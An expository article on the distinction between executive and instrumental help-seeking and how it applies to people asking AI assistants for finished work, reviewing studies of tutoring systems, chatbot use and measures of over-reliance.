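# Executive and instrumental help-seeking: when asking an AI assistant for finished work is over-reliance

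## The distinction between help to finish and help to learn

In educational psychology, help-seeking means asking a person or a system for help with a task. Psychologists divide it into two kinds. In executive help-seeking, a person wants someone else to solve the problem for them, as when a pupil asks a classmate for the answer to question six. In instrumental help-seeking, the person wants only the amount and kind of help that will let them solve it themselves, as when a pupil asks why you divide fractions by flipping the second one and multiplying. Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, introduced the distinction in 1981 and restated it in a review chapter, *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (1985).

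She was writing mostly about schoolchildren, who asked teachers, parents and each other for help. Education researchers now apply her terms to the messages students send to AI chatbots, which can write an essay or a working program on request. Many of these researchers treat executive requests as the bad ones, but it is much less obvious that they are bad outside a classroom. Asking for finished work may be over-reliance, which means relying on an assistant more than the circumstances warrant, whether by accepting its errors, losing an ability, or handing over something one had reason to do oneself. It may also be ordinary delegation, where a person hands over a task they don't intend to do themselves. The original definitions help distinguish the two, though most of the later literature has dropped some of what makes them useful for this.

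### How asking for help stopped counting as dependence

Psychologists in the 1950s and early 1960s used help-seeking as a measure of dependence. They believed children grow up by relying less on others, so they saw asking for help after the first few years as a sign of faulty upbringing. According to Nelson-Le Gall, asking for help came to suggest immaturity, passivity and even incompetence.

Research on adults also focused mostly on the drawbacks of asking for the person who asks. In one experiment that Nelson-Le Gall recounts, Tessler and Schwartz (1972) played recorded dialogues to college students and had them identify neurotic behaviour. The students could consult a set of guidelines. They were also told that doing well depended on their own mental health and intelligence, so that needing the guidelines would hurt their pride a little. Students with low self-esteem turned to the guidelines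 sooner and more often than students with high self-esteem. Nelson-Le Gall doubted that results like this applied to schools, because the tasks were strange and nearly all the subjects were adults.

Her larger complaint was that these researchers had considered the drawbacks of asking for help but not those of failing to ask. Achievement research at the time treated long persistence at a task as a sign of strong motivation. But a child may keep working at a problem without making progress because stopping to ask would look like failing. That child is rated as highly motivated but learns very little. She argued that asking is a skill that involves noticing that one is stuck, deciding to ask, choosing someone who can help, getting them to do it, and judging afterwards whether the help was any good. She drew on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children first do a task alongside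 an adult who plans and checks the work, and only later take over the planning and checking. Asking for the right sort of help is one way children come to do this themselves.

### The 1985 definitions

Nelson-Le Gall defines executive help-seeking as cases where a student intends "to have someone else solve a problem or attain a goal" on the student's behalf. Help-seeking is instrumental when the request appears aimed at learning how to solve such problems and the help is "limited to the amount and type needed to allow learners to solve problems" themselves. She expects executive help-seekers to be interested in ready-made solutions and instrumental help-seekers in hints and explanations, but this expectation is not part of the definition of executive help, which rests on intention. What a person intends, what they type and what they do with the answer can all differ.

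She also qualified the distinction in ways that matter a good deal when an adult is asking a machine for help. Some of the problems learners meet, she wrote, "undoubtedly call for executive help-seeking". She gave no example there, but one would be a pupil who can't start a geography exercise because the map file won't open. That pupil has no reason to study file formats first, so somebody should just open the file.

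She also attributed the harm to "continued reliance on others to provide more than is needed", which would hold back independent mastery and might lead to dependency. That describes a habit of getting excessive help, and a single request for an answer may involve neither habit nor excess. Schoolchildren nearly always need independent mastery, so she had no reason to ask what happens when a person neither needs nor wants it.

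She also thought nobody could judge a request for help without knowing whether the asker could have managed alone. Someone who could reach the goal "readily and economically without the mediation of others" should be judged differently from a child who could not reach it at all. The word "economically" excludes from the first group anyone who could reach the goal alone only with unreasonable effort.

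In a 1984 experiment she built this test into the procedure. Third and fifth graders gave a tentative answer, could then ask for help, and gave a final answer. She could use the tentative answers to check objectively whether a child had needed help. Both grades gave roughly equal numbers of correct tentative answers, but the fifth graders asked for help more often when they needed it and finished with fewer wrong answers. The younger children apparently had trouble telling when they were stuck. Fifth graders also preferred hints and explanations to bare answers more strongly than third graders did, but low-ability children, particularly boys, showed no such preference.

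In 1985, the evidence that answers without explanations harm learning was suggestive at best. Nelson-Le Gall cites work by Webb on junior high and high school students in small groups, where those who received explanations tended to learn more and those who received only solutions tended to learn less. Peterson and colleagues (1983) also found that second and third graders who received only answers tended to learn less, but they found no benefit from explanations, perhaps because children that young explain things badly to each other. These findings are correlational, and the low-ability children in Peterson's groups also tended to be the ones who got only answers, so it is hard to tell how much the answers held children back and how much struggling children simply received more of them.

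### What later authors kept

Later work has dropped most of the hedging. The encyclopedia entry *Help-seeking* (Yang and Stefaniak) puts "nonadaptive" in brackets after executive and "adaptive" after instrumental. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel, 2025) states that executive help-seeking "is considered non-adaptive" and describes a student trying to minimise effort. The bias against executive help-seeking starts with Nelson-Le Gall, who glossed it as "dependency-oriented" and instrumental help-seeking as "mastery-oriented". A hurried reader could adopt those labels and overlook the rest of her account.

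Some authors have also added conditions. *College Student's Academic Help-Seeking Behavior*, a 2023 review, says students seeking executive help want answers "without any effort on their part". *How Does Prior Knowledge Influence Learning Engagement?* (2020) describes them as obtaining answers "without understanding them". The condition about understanding resembles Nelson-Le Gall's observation that people who seek executive help with problems beyond their level seem more interested in the product than the process, though she didn't make this part of her definition. The condition about effort has no counterpart in her definition. Someone who struggles with a problem for two hours, gives up and asks for the answer is seeking executive help under her 1985 definition but not under the review's.

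A few writers have been more careful. *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026) describes executive help-seeking as offloading a task together with its cognitive work, and claims only that this "can" undermine learning. Protheroe (2009), in *An investigation into student academic help seeking behaviours*, kept the points that some problems may require executive help and that continued reliance on it does the damage. Unlike Nelson-Le Gall, though, he added the word "initially", which implies that students should grow out of executive help.

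Treating executive help-seeking as maladaptive does little harm in a school, where worksheets are set so that pupils will do the work themselves and almost any request for the answers defeats that purpose. For adults in general, the same assumption would mean that everyone who hires an accountant is behaving maladaptively.

### Neighbouring terms

Adaptive help-seeking is the educational psychologist Richard Newman's term. His *Adaptive Help Seeking* treats asking for help as one strategy of self-regulated learning, in which students set their own goals, monitor their progress and adjust. In a 1994 version, as Protheroe describes it, the student judges how hard the task is, decides whether help is necessary, asks in a way that suits the situation, and uses the help received. The term therefore covers the whole process, including the decision whether to ask, while "instrumental" describes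 the help a person wants. *Promoting Adaptive Help-Seeking in the Classroom* (2022), a brief for teachers from Oklahoma State University's Motivation in Classrooms Lab, gives the aim as a better chance of success now and less need for help later.

Expedient help-seeking is mostly another name for executive help-seeking, and surveys favour the term. One questionnaire item, in *Antecedents and consequences of academic help-seeking in online STEM learning*, has students rate how true it is that they "usually want someone to just give me the answer". Butler's *Determinants of Help Seeking* (1998) used "expedient" slightly differently, to describe a motive. Butler had 1,029 pupils aged 10 to 12 rate reasons for not asking for help in maths. The reasons included wanting to master the work alone, wanting to hide poor ability, and the expedient reason, that help wouldn't get the work done any faster.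 In a second study, with 272 pupils, Butler linked the expedient motive to executive requests.

Help avoidance means needing help and not asking for it. Luik, Naruskov and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education*, give the example of a student who skips the question or writes down any answer. Avoidance is neither executive nor instrumental help-seeking because the student doesn't ask for help, so a student who never asks for answers may not be doing well either.

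Arie Nadler's contrast between autonomous and dependent help-seeking looks nearly identical to Nelson-Le Gall's. Komissarouk and Nadler (2014), in *"I" Seek Autonomy, "We" Rely on Each Other*, define autonomy-oriented help-seeking as asking in order to learn how to fix a problem, and dependency-oriented help-seeking as asking a helper to fix it. But researchers have used the two contrasts differently. Nelson-Le Gall's terms describe particular instances of asking, whereas *Dispositional differences in seeking autonomy- or dependency-oriented help* used five studies in three cultural populations to develop a questionnaire that measures Nadler's two types as lasting personal styles. Others have since applied a similar contrast to employees. Protheroe objects that calling one kind of help-seeking "dependent" brings back the old stigma. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to the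 way Nelson-Le Gall explains the terms.

### One formula, two messages

Suppose a shop manager keeps her sales in a spreadsheet, with the region in column A, the month in column B and the amount in column C. She has a SUMIF formula that totals sales for the North region, but she can't work out how to total only North's March sales.

She could ask an assistant for a formula that adds up column C for North in March. The assistant returns a SUMIFS formula, she pastes it in, and it works. Or she could explain that her SUMIF handles one condition, ask how to add a second, and ask the assistant not to write the whole formula. The assistant replies that SUMIFS takes several conditions, and that the column of amounts goes first, not last as in SUMIF. She writes the formula, gets the order wrong once, and fixes it.

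The first message is a direct-answer request, which is any request for the solution or finished product, whatever its purpose. It is also executive help-seeking, because she wants only the total. The second message is instrumental help-seeking, because she wants the method and only as much help as she needs to finish the job herself.

Whether the first message does her any harm depends on facts that aren't in it. If she makes this report once a year, she has no habit of asking and is hardly neglecting a skill she needs. If she makes it every Monday and sends the same request each time, that looks a lot like continued reliance on more help than she needs, and she will still be stuck if the assistant is down one week. She may also know SUMIFS well and be saving herself forty seconds. In that case, the necessity test oddly counts the help as unnecessary because she could have written the formula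 quickly and easily herself, even though she had nothing left to learn from doing so. The 1985 scheme was made for people who are still learning a skill, and it has no obvious category for someone who already has it.

### Tutors and general assistants

A tutor is a person or program whose purpose is to help a learner progress, and who may withhold an answer for that reason. The good teachers in Nelson-Le Gall's chapter, who may be parents or more capable classmates, fit this definition. They help with what a child can do with guidance but not yet alone, which Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. Mentors of adult apprentices similarly give more help when the apprentice needs it. A learner who asks such a helper for the answer may well get a question back. Protheroe filmed eight students in sessions at a learning support centre in New Zealand, and concluded that the tutor's actions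 could also prompt executive requests, instrumental ones, or mixtures of the two.

A general assistant is an AI system that supplies answers, text or code on request and has no set teaching purpose. Valle Torre and colleagues observe that standard language models prioritize finishing the task over deeper understanding and typically give complete explanations, which they liken to bottom-out hints. In older tutoring programs, a student could click through a series of increasingly revealing hints until the last, the bottom-out hint, gave the answer to the step, whereas a general assistant tends to give the answer straight away.

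The same software can give either kind of help, however. The Dutch high school classes that Valle Torre and colleagues studied used Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, with instructions to act as a Socratic tutor and avoid giving direct solutions. Without those instructions, it is a general assistant. The instructions also didn't determine how students asked for help. In the first half of one class's course, 19.2% of the messages were questions that students had copied directly from the exercise notebook.

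Asking a colleague or a teacher for help also means owing a small favor and admitting to not knowing something, and a general assistant removes most of that burden. Human helpers also ignore or turn down some requests, while an assistant answers all of them. In classrooms that Nelson-Le Gall and a co-worker observed, average-ability pupils had their requests ignored or rejected more often than either the strongest or the weakest pupils did. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and Qu in which asking AI instead of colleagues left workers feeling less indebted and more autonomous, and led them to ask the AI for more help later. Luik and colleagues surveyed students on a university database course and found that those who felt more threatened by asking for help reported using AI more often and for a wider range of activities. This result is consistent with students using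 AI to avoid embarrassment, but a single survey can't establish that motive.

Private help that is easy to get benefits children who would otherwise have stayed stuck, but it also removes some of the friction that discouraged people from asking for more than they needed. When a student works with a tutor, either of them can limit the help to what the student needs. With a general assistant, that job falls almost entirely to the person asking, who has to know how much help they need. The third graders in the 1984 experiment were not very good at judging this.

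## What the labels classify: the goal, the request or the use of the answer

Researchers classify help-seeking as "executive" by what a person wants, what they ask for, or what they do with the reply. Nelson-Le Gall's definition concerns only what the person wants. Luik and colleagues say they divide help-seeking by students' goals, but they define the executive kind as "seeking direct answers or solutions", which describes a request. Valle Torre and colleagues define it by the wish to save effort and illustrate it with the wording of a message. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Regulating the AI Tutor*, describe students who obtain "completed solutions that bypass learning-relevant effort". Whether a completed solution bypasses that effort depends on what the student does after reading it.

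A person's goal, request and use of the answer can easily differ in whether they are executive or instrumental. They usually match when a pupil copies a worksheet answer from a friend. The pupil wants the answer, asks for it and does nothing more with it, so in a classroom one word can describe all three without much confusion. Another example is the question of how likely you are to throw at least one six in four throws of a die. The easiest method is to work out the chance of throwing no six, which is 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6, and subtract it from 1, which gives about 52%. Someone with this question can want the answer or the method, ask for either, and then just take the answer or learn from it, which makes eight combinations.

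| Goal and request | Works through the reply | Takes the reply and moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the number, asks for the number | A man settling a bet sees that the reply subtracts something from 1, wonders why, and works it out | He reads "52%" and collects his winnings |
| Wants to learn the method, asks for the full solution | A student who has been stuck for half an hour goes through the solution line by line, then covers it up and redoes it | She means to study the solution, copies it into her notes and never looks at it again |
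| Wants the number, asks for hints | A student whose homework program won't give answers asks for a hint, and it turns out to be enough for him to do the rest | He keeps asking for hints until one of them gives the number away |
| Wants to learn the method, asks for a hint | She learns that she should start with the chance of no six, finishes the problem and sees why it works | She follows the hint correctly without seeing why it works |

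Judged by goal, request and use of the answer, the man who read "52%" and settled his bet was seeking executive help, and the student who finished the problem from a hint and saw why it worked was seeking instrumental help. In the other cases, the label depends on which of these a researcher measures. A researcher who counted requests would put the student who studied the full solution in the same category as the man with the bet, though she probably learned more than the student who followed a hint without understanding it.

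### What students say they want

Researchers can't observe a goal directly, so they mostly ask people about theirs. *Investigating the Drivers of Generative AI Help-Seeking*, presented in April 2026, used a survey of 1,015 students at US colleges and universities to find out what predicts their intention to seek instrumental or executive help from AI. It used a structural equation model, which infers broad traits from groups of survey answers and estimates how strongly the traits predict one another. The traits were students' attitudes, the norms they perceived, and how much control they felt they had. Students who trusted AI content more had more positive attitudes, and, surprisingly, so did students who worried more about relying on AI. Students whose professors encouraged AI use, or whose degree courses taught it, perceived stronger norms. Those who used AI more, or felt more confident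 about getting help from it, reported more control. But none of the three traits significantly predicted students' intention to seek either kind of help.

*Help-Seeking 2.0*, presented at the same meeting, found clearer patterns among STEM undergraduates. It used an expectancy-value-cost framework, which explains motivation by how well people expect to do at a task, what they value in it and what they see as its costs. Students with lower expectations of success, less intrinsic interest and a stronger sense of the costs sought more expedient help from AI. Those who saw more practical use in the task tended to seek instrumental help. In this framework, the beliefs usually concern coursework. If they did here, the two studies fit together fairly well, since students' feelings about their courses were a better guide to the kind of help they would seek than their feelings about AI, which were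 a poor guide.

How often a student uses AI may be a poor guide too. In *How, Not How Much?*, Tsarmpou, Gavroglou and colleagues surveyed 107 undergraduates and compared those who used AI to learn with those who used it to complete tasks. Those who used it to learn reported higher academic engagement, although both groups used AI about equally often. Across the sample, heavier users were less engaged, and this link grew stronger when the researchers controlled for AI literacy. They suggest that treating AI as a thinking partner or as a source of answers may matter more than the amount of use. Prior interest could also explain the difference between the groups, since students who are already interested in a subject have more reason to ask for explanations, and a single survey can't distinguish between the two accounts.

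*Efficiency vs. effectiveness* (2026) is an interview study of 20 science and engineering students at a large Swedish university. The students typically tried a problem alone first. If they needed help, they went to ChatGPT because it was easy to ask, then to classmates to talk through concepts, and to instructors for complex or high-stakes questions. They said they checked the chatbot's output against course materials or with other people. They favoured instrumental help, which let them keep control of the problem-solving. But they also used chatbots to speed up routine work, which need not be instrumental, as when a student has a chatbot reformat her references only to get the finished list.

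Self-reports like these have several weaknesses. Students know that teachers would rather they asked for explanations, so they have some reason to overstate how often they do. Even honest students may not remember what they typed just before a deadline. Many survey items also ask what people usually want, but the same person may want explanations in a statistics course and finished answers in a compulsory course she dislikes. And a student who truthfully reports wanting an explanation may not have read it.

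### What students ask for

Abdelghani and colleagues measured goals and requests in the same students, so their results can show how well the two agree. The students were 98 ninth graders, aged 14 and 15, at three academic secondary schools in south-west Germany. They practised mathematical modelling for an upcoming exam with a tutor that ran on Mistral Large, a general-purpose language model. Before starting, they chose their goals from a list of eight. Step-by-step examples were the most popular, at 82.9%, and 69.7% wanted the tutor to check their understanding. Only 11.8% chose "just give me the final solutions", though 36.8% wanted to finish as quickly as possible.

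The researchers then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify all 808 messages that the students sent. On average, 75.1% of a student's requests were instrumental and 24.9% were executive. Among students who had said they wanted final solutions, 46.4% of requests were executive, compared with 19.2% among the rest. So the goal made a difference, but even students who wanted final solutions made more instrumental requests than executive ones. Wanting explanations, checks or step-by-step support had no significant relation to asking for them. Although most students wanted the tutor to check their understanding, only 16.3% of requests were for verification.

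These figures are provisional, since human experts were still checking Gemini's classifications when the paper came out. The comparison also includes at most a dozen students who wanted final solutions. The program required every student to send at least six valid messages, and half sent seven or fewer. A student who got her answer from the first message still had to send five more, and some of those may have been classified as instrumental only because she had to write something.

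Asking mostly instrumental questions did not obviously help these students, whose average score fell from 67.5% on the pre-test to 56.9% on the post-test. But the pre-test covered linear and quadratic problems and the post-test covered mathematical modelling, so the fall may only mean the second test was harder. The study also had no comparison group without the tutor. The researchers suggest that an instrumental request can be shallow when the student doesn't check whether the reply answered the question.

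Totals for a whole conversation may also hide changes within it. A student who begins by asking for an answer and ends by asking why it works would have the same totals as one who does the reverse. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) reports that changes in the depth of students' requests predicted how well they later did without the AI.

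Older tutoring programs produce a simpler record because students ask for help by clicking a button. Sale and Muldner's *Learning with an algebra computer tutor* reproduces a sequence of hints from the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program that many of these studies use. The student has to find the radius of a circle. The first hint is an instruction to enter the radius, the second is a question about how to calculate it from the diameter, the third gives the rule that a radius is half a diameter, and the last, called the bottom-out hint, gives the number, 46.5.

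Many students click through a tutor's hints without reading them to get to the answer. *Limitations of Student Control* (Aleven and Koedinger, 2000) found that students using a geometry tutor viewed 68% of the hint levels before the last for under one second. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues) reported that fast help requests made one after another were 30% of students' actions. Judged by their requests, these students were seeking executive help.

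Researchers have tried to detect bad help-seeking automatically. In *Toward Tutoring Help Seeking*, Aleven, McLaren, Roll and colleagues (2004) wrote 57 rules for productive and unproductive behaviour and tested them on existing logs. The rules, which later became the basis of a program called the Help Tutor, classed 72% of all actions as unproductive. These included using hints to find answers without trying to understand them, but also avoiding help that would probably have been useful and acting too fast to have thought much. A later version of the model flagged only about a sixth of actions. The difference probably comes more from changes to the rules than from changes in students' behaviour.

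Students also don't always seek the answer when it is available. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett, Koedinger and colleagues, 1995) describes a tutor for the programming language Lisp that commented on errors only if the student asked. In 90% of exercises, students finished a preliminary solution before asking for any feedback. They averaged 58% on later tests, which was not significantly different from the 55% averaged by students whose tutor had corrected every error immediately. A third group, who could find out only whether a solution was correct, failed to solve a quarter of the exercises and averaged 43% on the tests.

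### What students do with the answer

According to LearnLab's *Clicking through hints*, students who click quickly through hints typically spend some time studying the bottom-out hint, which tells them what to enter, before they enter it. They have asked for the answer as directly as the program allows, but they may still be learning from it.

Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008), in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples*, tried to identify which students were using the tutor's final hints as worked examples. A worked example is a problem with its solution written out for the learner to study. There is good evidence that people learn best from a mix of worked examples and problems they solve with support. One reason may be self-explanation, in which learners work out for themselves why a step or solution is right. In the geometry tutor, the bottom-out hint gives the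 answer and leaves the student only to type it in, so it can serve as a small worked example. The tutor has no button for requesting a worked example, so clicking through all the hints may be the easiest way for a student who needs one to get it.

On this view, how much a student learns from a bottom-out hint should depend on how long she thinks about it. Shih and colleagues estimated this thinking time from the tutor's logs. Their method didn't require knowing whether she was looking for an example or trying to avoid the work.

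Some students think about a hint before they type the answer. The logged time between the hint and the answer includes both thinking and typing. To remove the typing time, the researchers subtracted the student's fastest time on any answer step, usually about one second, because they assumed she had done almost no thinking on that step.

Other students type the answer first and then think about why it was right. This is harder to measure because the log has no separate entry for it. If a student spends five seconds looking back at the last step, those seconds are logged as part of her time on the next one. The researchers therefore compared her typical time on a step after using a bottom-out hint with her typical time after managing without one. They assumed that students hardly look back at a step they solved unaided, so they counted any extra time after a hint as time spent thinking about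 the hint.

Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{hint time} = (T_1 - E) + (T_2 - T_0)$$

where $T_1$ is the student's median time to enter a correct answer after a bottom-out hint, $E$ is her fastest entry time, $T_2$ is her median time on the step that follows, and $T_0$ is her median time on a step that follows one she did without a bottom-out hint. Suppose these are 9, 1, 14 and 10 seconds. She typically thinks for 8 seconds before entering the answer and 4 seconds afterwards, so her hint time is 12 seconds. The researchers used medians because a few of the recorded times were enormous. The longest was over 25 minutes, and that student had probably wandered off. The method gives one figure for each student and can't tell whether she thought hard about any particular hint.

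The logs came from an earlier experiment with two groups. Students in the control group only had to solve the problems. Among the 18 of them with enough data, hint time correlated at 0.48 with learning gain, the change from pre-test to post-test adjusted for how much room the student had to improve. Total time on the problems correlated at only 0.23 with gain, so the time spent on hints apparently mattered, not slowness in general. Hint time was almost unrelated to pre-test scores, at 0.04, so the students who thought longest about hints weren't simply the ones who started out ahead.

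In the other group, 19 students also had to name the theorem that justified each correct answer. This let the researchers measure thinking after the answer more directly, from the time students spent on the justification. Here the correlation between hint time and learning gain was 0.41.

The groups are very small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 0.02 to 0.77 for the 0.48 and from about −0.05 to 0.73 for the 0.41. Shih and colleagues also found that students whose hint time increased during the course tended to learn more, with a correlation of 0.38, but there were only 15 students, and those whose hint time increased also tended to have higher pre-test scores. Students who think carefully about hints may also think carefully about everything else. The study makes it plausible that students learn by thinking about answers they asked for, but it can't show that careless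 students would learn anything from being made to look at the answer for longer.

The same approach would be hard to use with a general assistant. A geometry tutor records the student's next step, but someone who gets a paragraph from a chatbot may paste it into a document and close the window, leaving no record in the chat of how they used it. The approach is easier to use when the conversation continues, as when programmers have an assistant write code and then ask it about the code.

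Other evidence on worked examples is less encouraging. Sale and Muldner cite VanLehn's finding that students who had examples to hand while solving problems on paper often copied from them and missed chances to learn. They also cite two experiments in which students learned more from a tutoring program when its examples were less similar to the problem they had to solve. A student can copy the solution from a very similar example with small changes, and can copy the answer from a bottom-out hint without changing anything.

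Anderson and colleagues compared two versions of the Lisp tutor, one that explained students' errors and one that did not. Students who got explanations did better while using the tutor. They made errors 15% of the time when applying a programming rule, against 22% without explanations, and they fixed 65% of their errors at the first attempt, against 38%. But they did no better on later tests. They got 90% correct on a quiz straight afterwards, against 91% for students without explanations, and 76% on the final exam, against 80%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

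The students in this experiment had enough practice problems to reach a high standard with or without explanations, and Anderson and colleagues think the explanations mainly helped them get there faster. McKendree (1990) found a lasting benefit from explanations in a geometry tutor that gave everyone a fixed number of problems, but only after she rewrote the feedback to suit the specific problems. Some of her students without the feedback finished the exercises and still had their misunderstandings. Bare corrections seem to do little lasting damage when the learner has to keep solving problems until she can do them, but a person who gets a finished formula from an assistant usually has no more problems to solve.

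Sale and Muldner tested the difference between hints and answers more directly. They divided 50 undergraduates between two versions of an algebra tutor. In one version, every hint gave the exact equation to type in. In the other, hints only described the next step, such as moving b to the other side by addition, and never gave the equation, however often students clicked. The students had 40 minutes for 12 problems and then took a test on paper. After adjustment for pre-test scores, the two groups did almost equally well (p = 0.75, with 47 students in the analysis). An experiment this small could easily miss a modest difference. But Chi and colleagues (2001) had also found that students of human tutors scored about equally well whether the tutors could give detailed help or only general prompts.

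### Why people who ask more often score lower

Many studies find that the students who ask for the most help do worst on tests. Struggling students have more reason to ask, so these findings don't show that the help harmed them. This is a selection effect, in which people who choose to do something differ from those who don't in ways that affect the result.

The effect can make useful help look harmful. Suppose strong students would score 80 on a test without help, and weak students would score 50. Each strong student asks for two answers and learns nothing from them, while each weak student asks for ten and learns enough to score 60. The students who asked for more answers score 20 points lower than the others, even though asking raised their scores by ten points.

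Something like this may have happened in Sale and Muldner's experiment. Among students whose hints gave the answer, each extra hint was associated with a post-test score about 0.37 points lower out of 40, after adjusting for pre-test scores. These students used 15.6 hints on average, so if the hints had caused the drop, they would have lowered the typical student's score by nearly six points. The group should then have done clearly worse than the students who could not get answers, but it didn't. More likely, the students having the most trouble asked for the most hints. Adjusting for pre-test scores didn't remove this effect, probably because 11 algebra questions can't capture everything that makes one student struggle more than another.

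Among students whose hints withheld the answer, the same calculation shows almost no relation between the number of hints and the post-test score. Sale and Muldner also plotted hints against simple improvement from pre-test to post-test. In that plot, students who used more of these general hints improved more, while the number of answer-giving hints made little difference. So general hints may have had some advantage for students who used them a lot. But students chose how many hints to take, and only the type of hint was assigned, so the comparison between the two groups is the safer evidence.

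The same difficulty affects studies of chatbots. Chen (2026), in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?*, reports that in one classroom, students who used a chatbot more tended to do worse in the exam, while use of a structured tool for reviewing proofs was not linked to worse results. The chatbot may have made it too easy to avoid thinking, or struggling students may have used it more, since a student who is completely lost can still ask a chatbot something but may have no proof to submit for review. In the survey reported in *Help-Seeking 2.0*, students who sought more expedient help from AI also had lower expectations of success. If those expectations were at all accurate, these students would have scored lower with or without the AI.

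Researchers can reduce the problem by looking at individual steps instead of comparing students' totals. *On the Benefits of Seeking (and Avoiding) Help in Online Problem-Solving Environments* (Roll, Baker and colleagues, 2014) examined what geometry students did on each step and how well they later did on steps that needed the same skill. On steps where students had little of the skill, trying without help was associated with better learning than asking for help, even though these were the steps on which they seemed to need help most. The hints may have been no use to students who didn't yet know the basics, or a failed attempt may have taught them more than a hint would. Selection could also explain some of the difference, since students who try a step alone may know more about it than the program estimated.

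Among adults using general assistants, selection can also work in the opposite direction. The shop manager who knows SUMIFS well and asks for the formula to save forty seconds would do fine on a spreadsheet test. In a survey with enough people like her, asking for finished formulas would correlate with spreadsheet skill, and it would be just as wrong to conclude that asking had improved their skill.

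## Three meanings of over-reliance on an assistant

The shop manager who asks for a SUMIFS formula to save forty seconds may be good at spreadsheets and still paste in one that adds up the wrong column. Some researchers would then say she had over-relied on the assistant. Others would say so only if she could no longer write the formula herself, and others only if she had some reason to write it herself.

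The literature calls all of these over-reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as accepting incorrect recommendations from a language model. *Brainrot* (2026) defines it as excessive delegation "at the expense of one's own capabilities". According to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), the common definition covers both adopting wrong output and delegating when it is undesirable to do so. A person can easily do one of these without the others, so evidence of one is weak evidence of the rest.

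### Accepting wrong output

The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of the assistant's wrong answers that a person accepts. Rejecting its right answers is under-reliance, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance in this sense, and eight reported under-reliance.

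This share doesn't distinguish between someone the assistant misled and someone who would have made the same mistake alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people therefore answered a question, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. With both answers, researchers can calculate two rates that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers changed to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

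$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against the AI's wrong advice}}{\text{cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

Someone who can always tell good advice from bad scores 1 on both, while someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Many experiments also measure how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for these two rates too. Neither rate accounts for whether the AI was right, so a high rate may only mean that the advice was good.

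Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. If an assistant is right much more often than you are, and you can't tell when it is wrong, you do best by following it every time, even though you will then accept all its mistakes. They define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would, counting only the cases where person and AI disagree. They also distinguish the loss caused by following it too often or too seldom from the loss caused by following it on the wrong occasions, since a person may accept the right proportion of advice and still pick the bad advice.

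All these measures suit a question with one right answer better than a request for finished work. Someone who asks for a report usually hasn't written one first, so there is no initial answer to compare, and the report may be sound except for two sentences. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) similarly criticizes applying the older measures to generated text. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output people edit, or whether they achieve their goals. The amount of editing is a doubtful measure by itself, since a good report may not need any.

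### Losing the ability, or never gaining it

Over-reliance in this sense is measured by unaided performance, or how well a person does on a similar task once the help is gone. Ibrahim and colleagues call the habit of substituting an assistant for one's own judgement and learning "overdependence", and keep "overreliance" for individual failures of judgement. They think each can occur without the other. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports the loss of ability that its title describes. An OECD review, summarised in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), also found several studies in which people did better with generative AI, but the advantage disappeared, and sometimes reversed, once they lost access to it.

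Researchers can show that people have lost an ability by comparing them with their own earlier performance, but to show that people failed to gain one, they need a comparison group who practised without the assistant. A student who learns less with an assistant than she would have learned without it may still improve between a test before and a test after. Surveys at a single point in time can't establish either, as *A minimal dynamical model* notes about the link between heavier AI use and weaker critical thinking.

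Ibrahim and colleagues accept that people may reasonably let their mental arithmetic slow down, because calculators are reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill and most mistakes do little harm. They worry more about assistants, which are less reliable than calculators and which people use for reasoning and writing in general. People also need some of the same skills to check the assistant's work. Someone who has forgotten how SUMIFS works will probably be worse at noticing a bad formula, and so may accept more errors.

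### Delegating what one had reason to do oneself

A best man who has an assistant write his speech may get an excellent speech and lose none of his ability to write one. But if the guests wanted to hear what he thinks of his friend, he had a reason to write it himself. This kind of over-reliance has no standard measure because researchers seldom know what reasons people had to do the work themselves.

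*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. It used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Among other things, the ratings covered whether people handed over moral judgements, and whether they handed over decisions or actions that depend on their values. Severe cases of each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. When moderate cases and conversations that might give someone false beliefs were included, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development.

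In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were romantically interested in, and apparently sent the assistant's messages word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since a person who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot.

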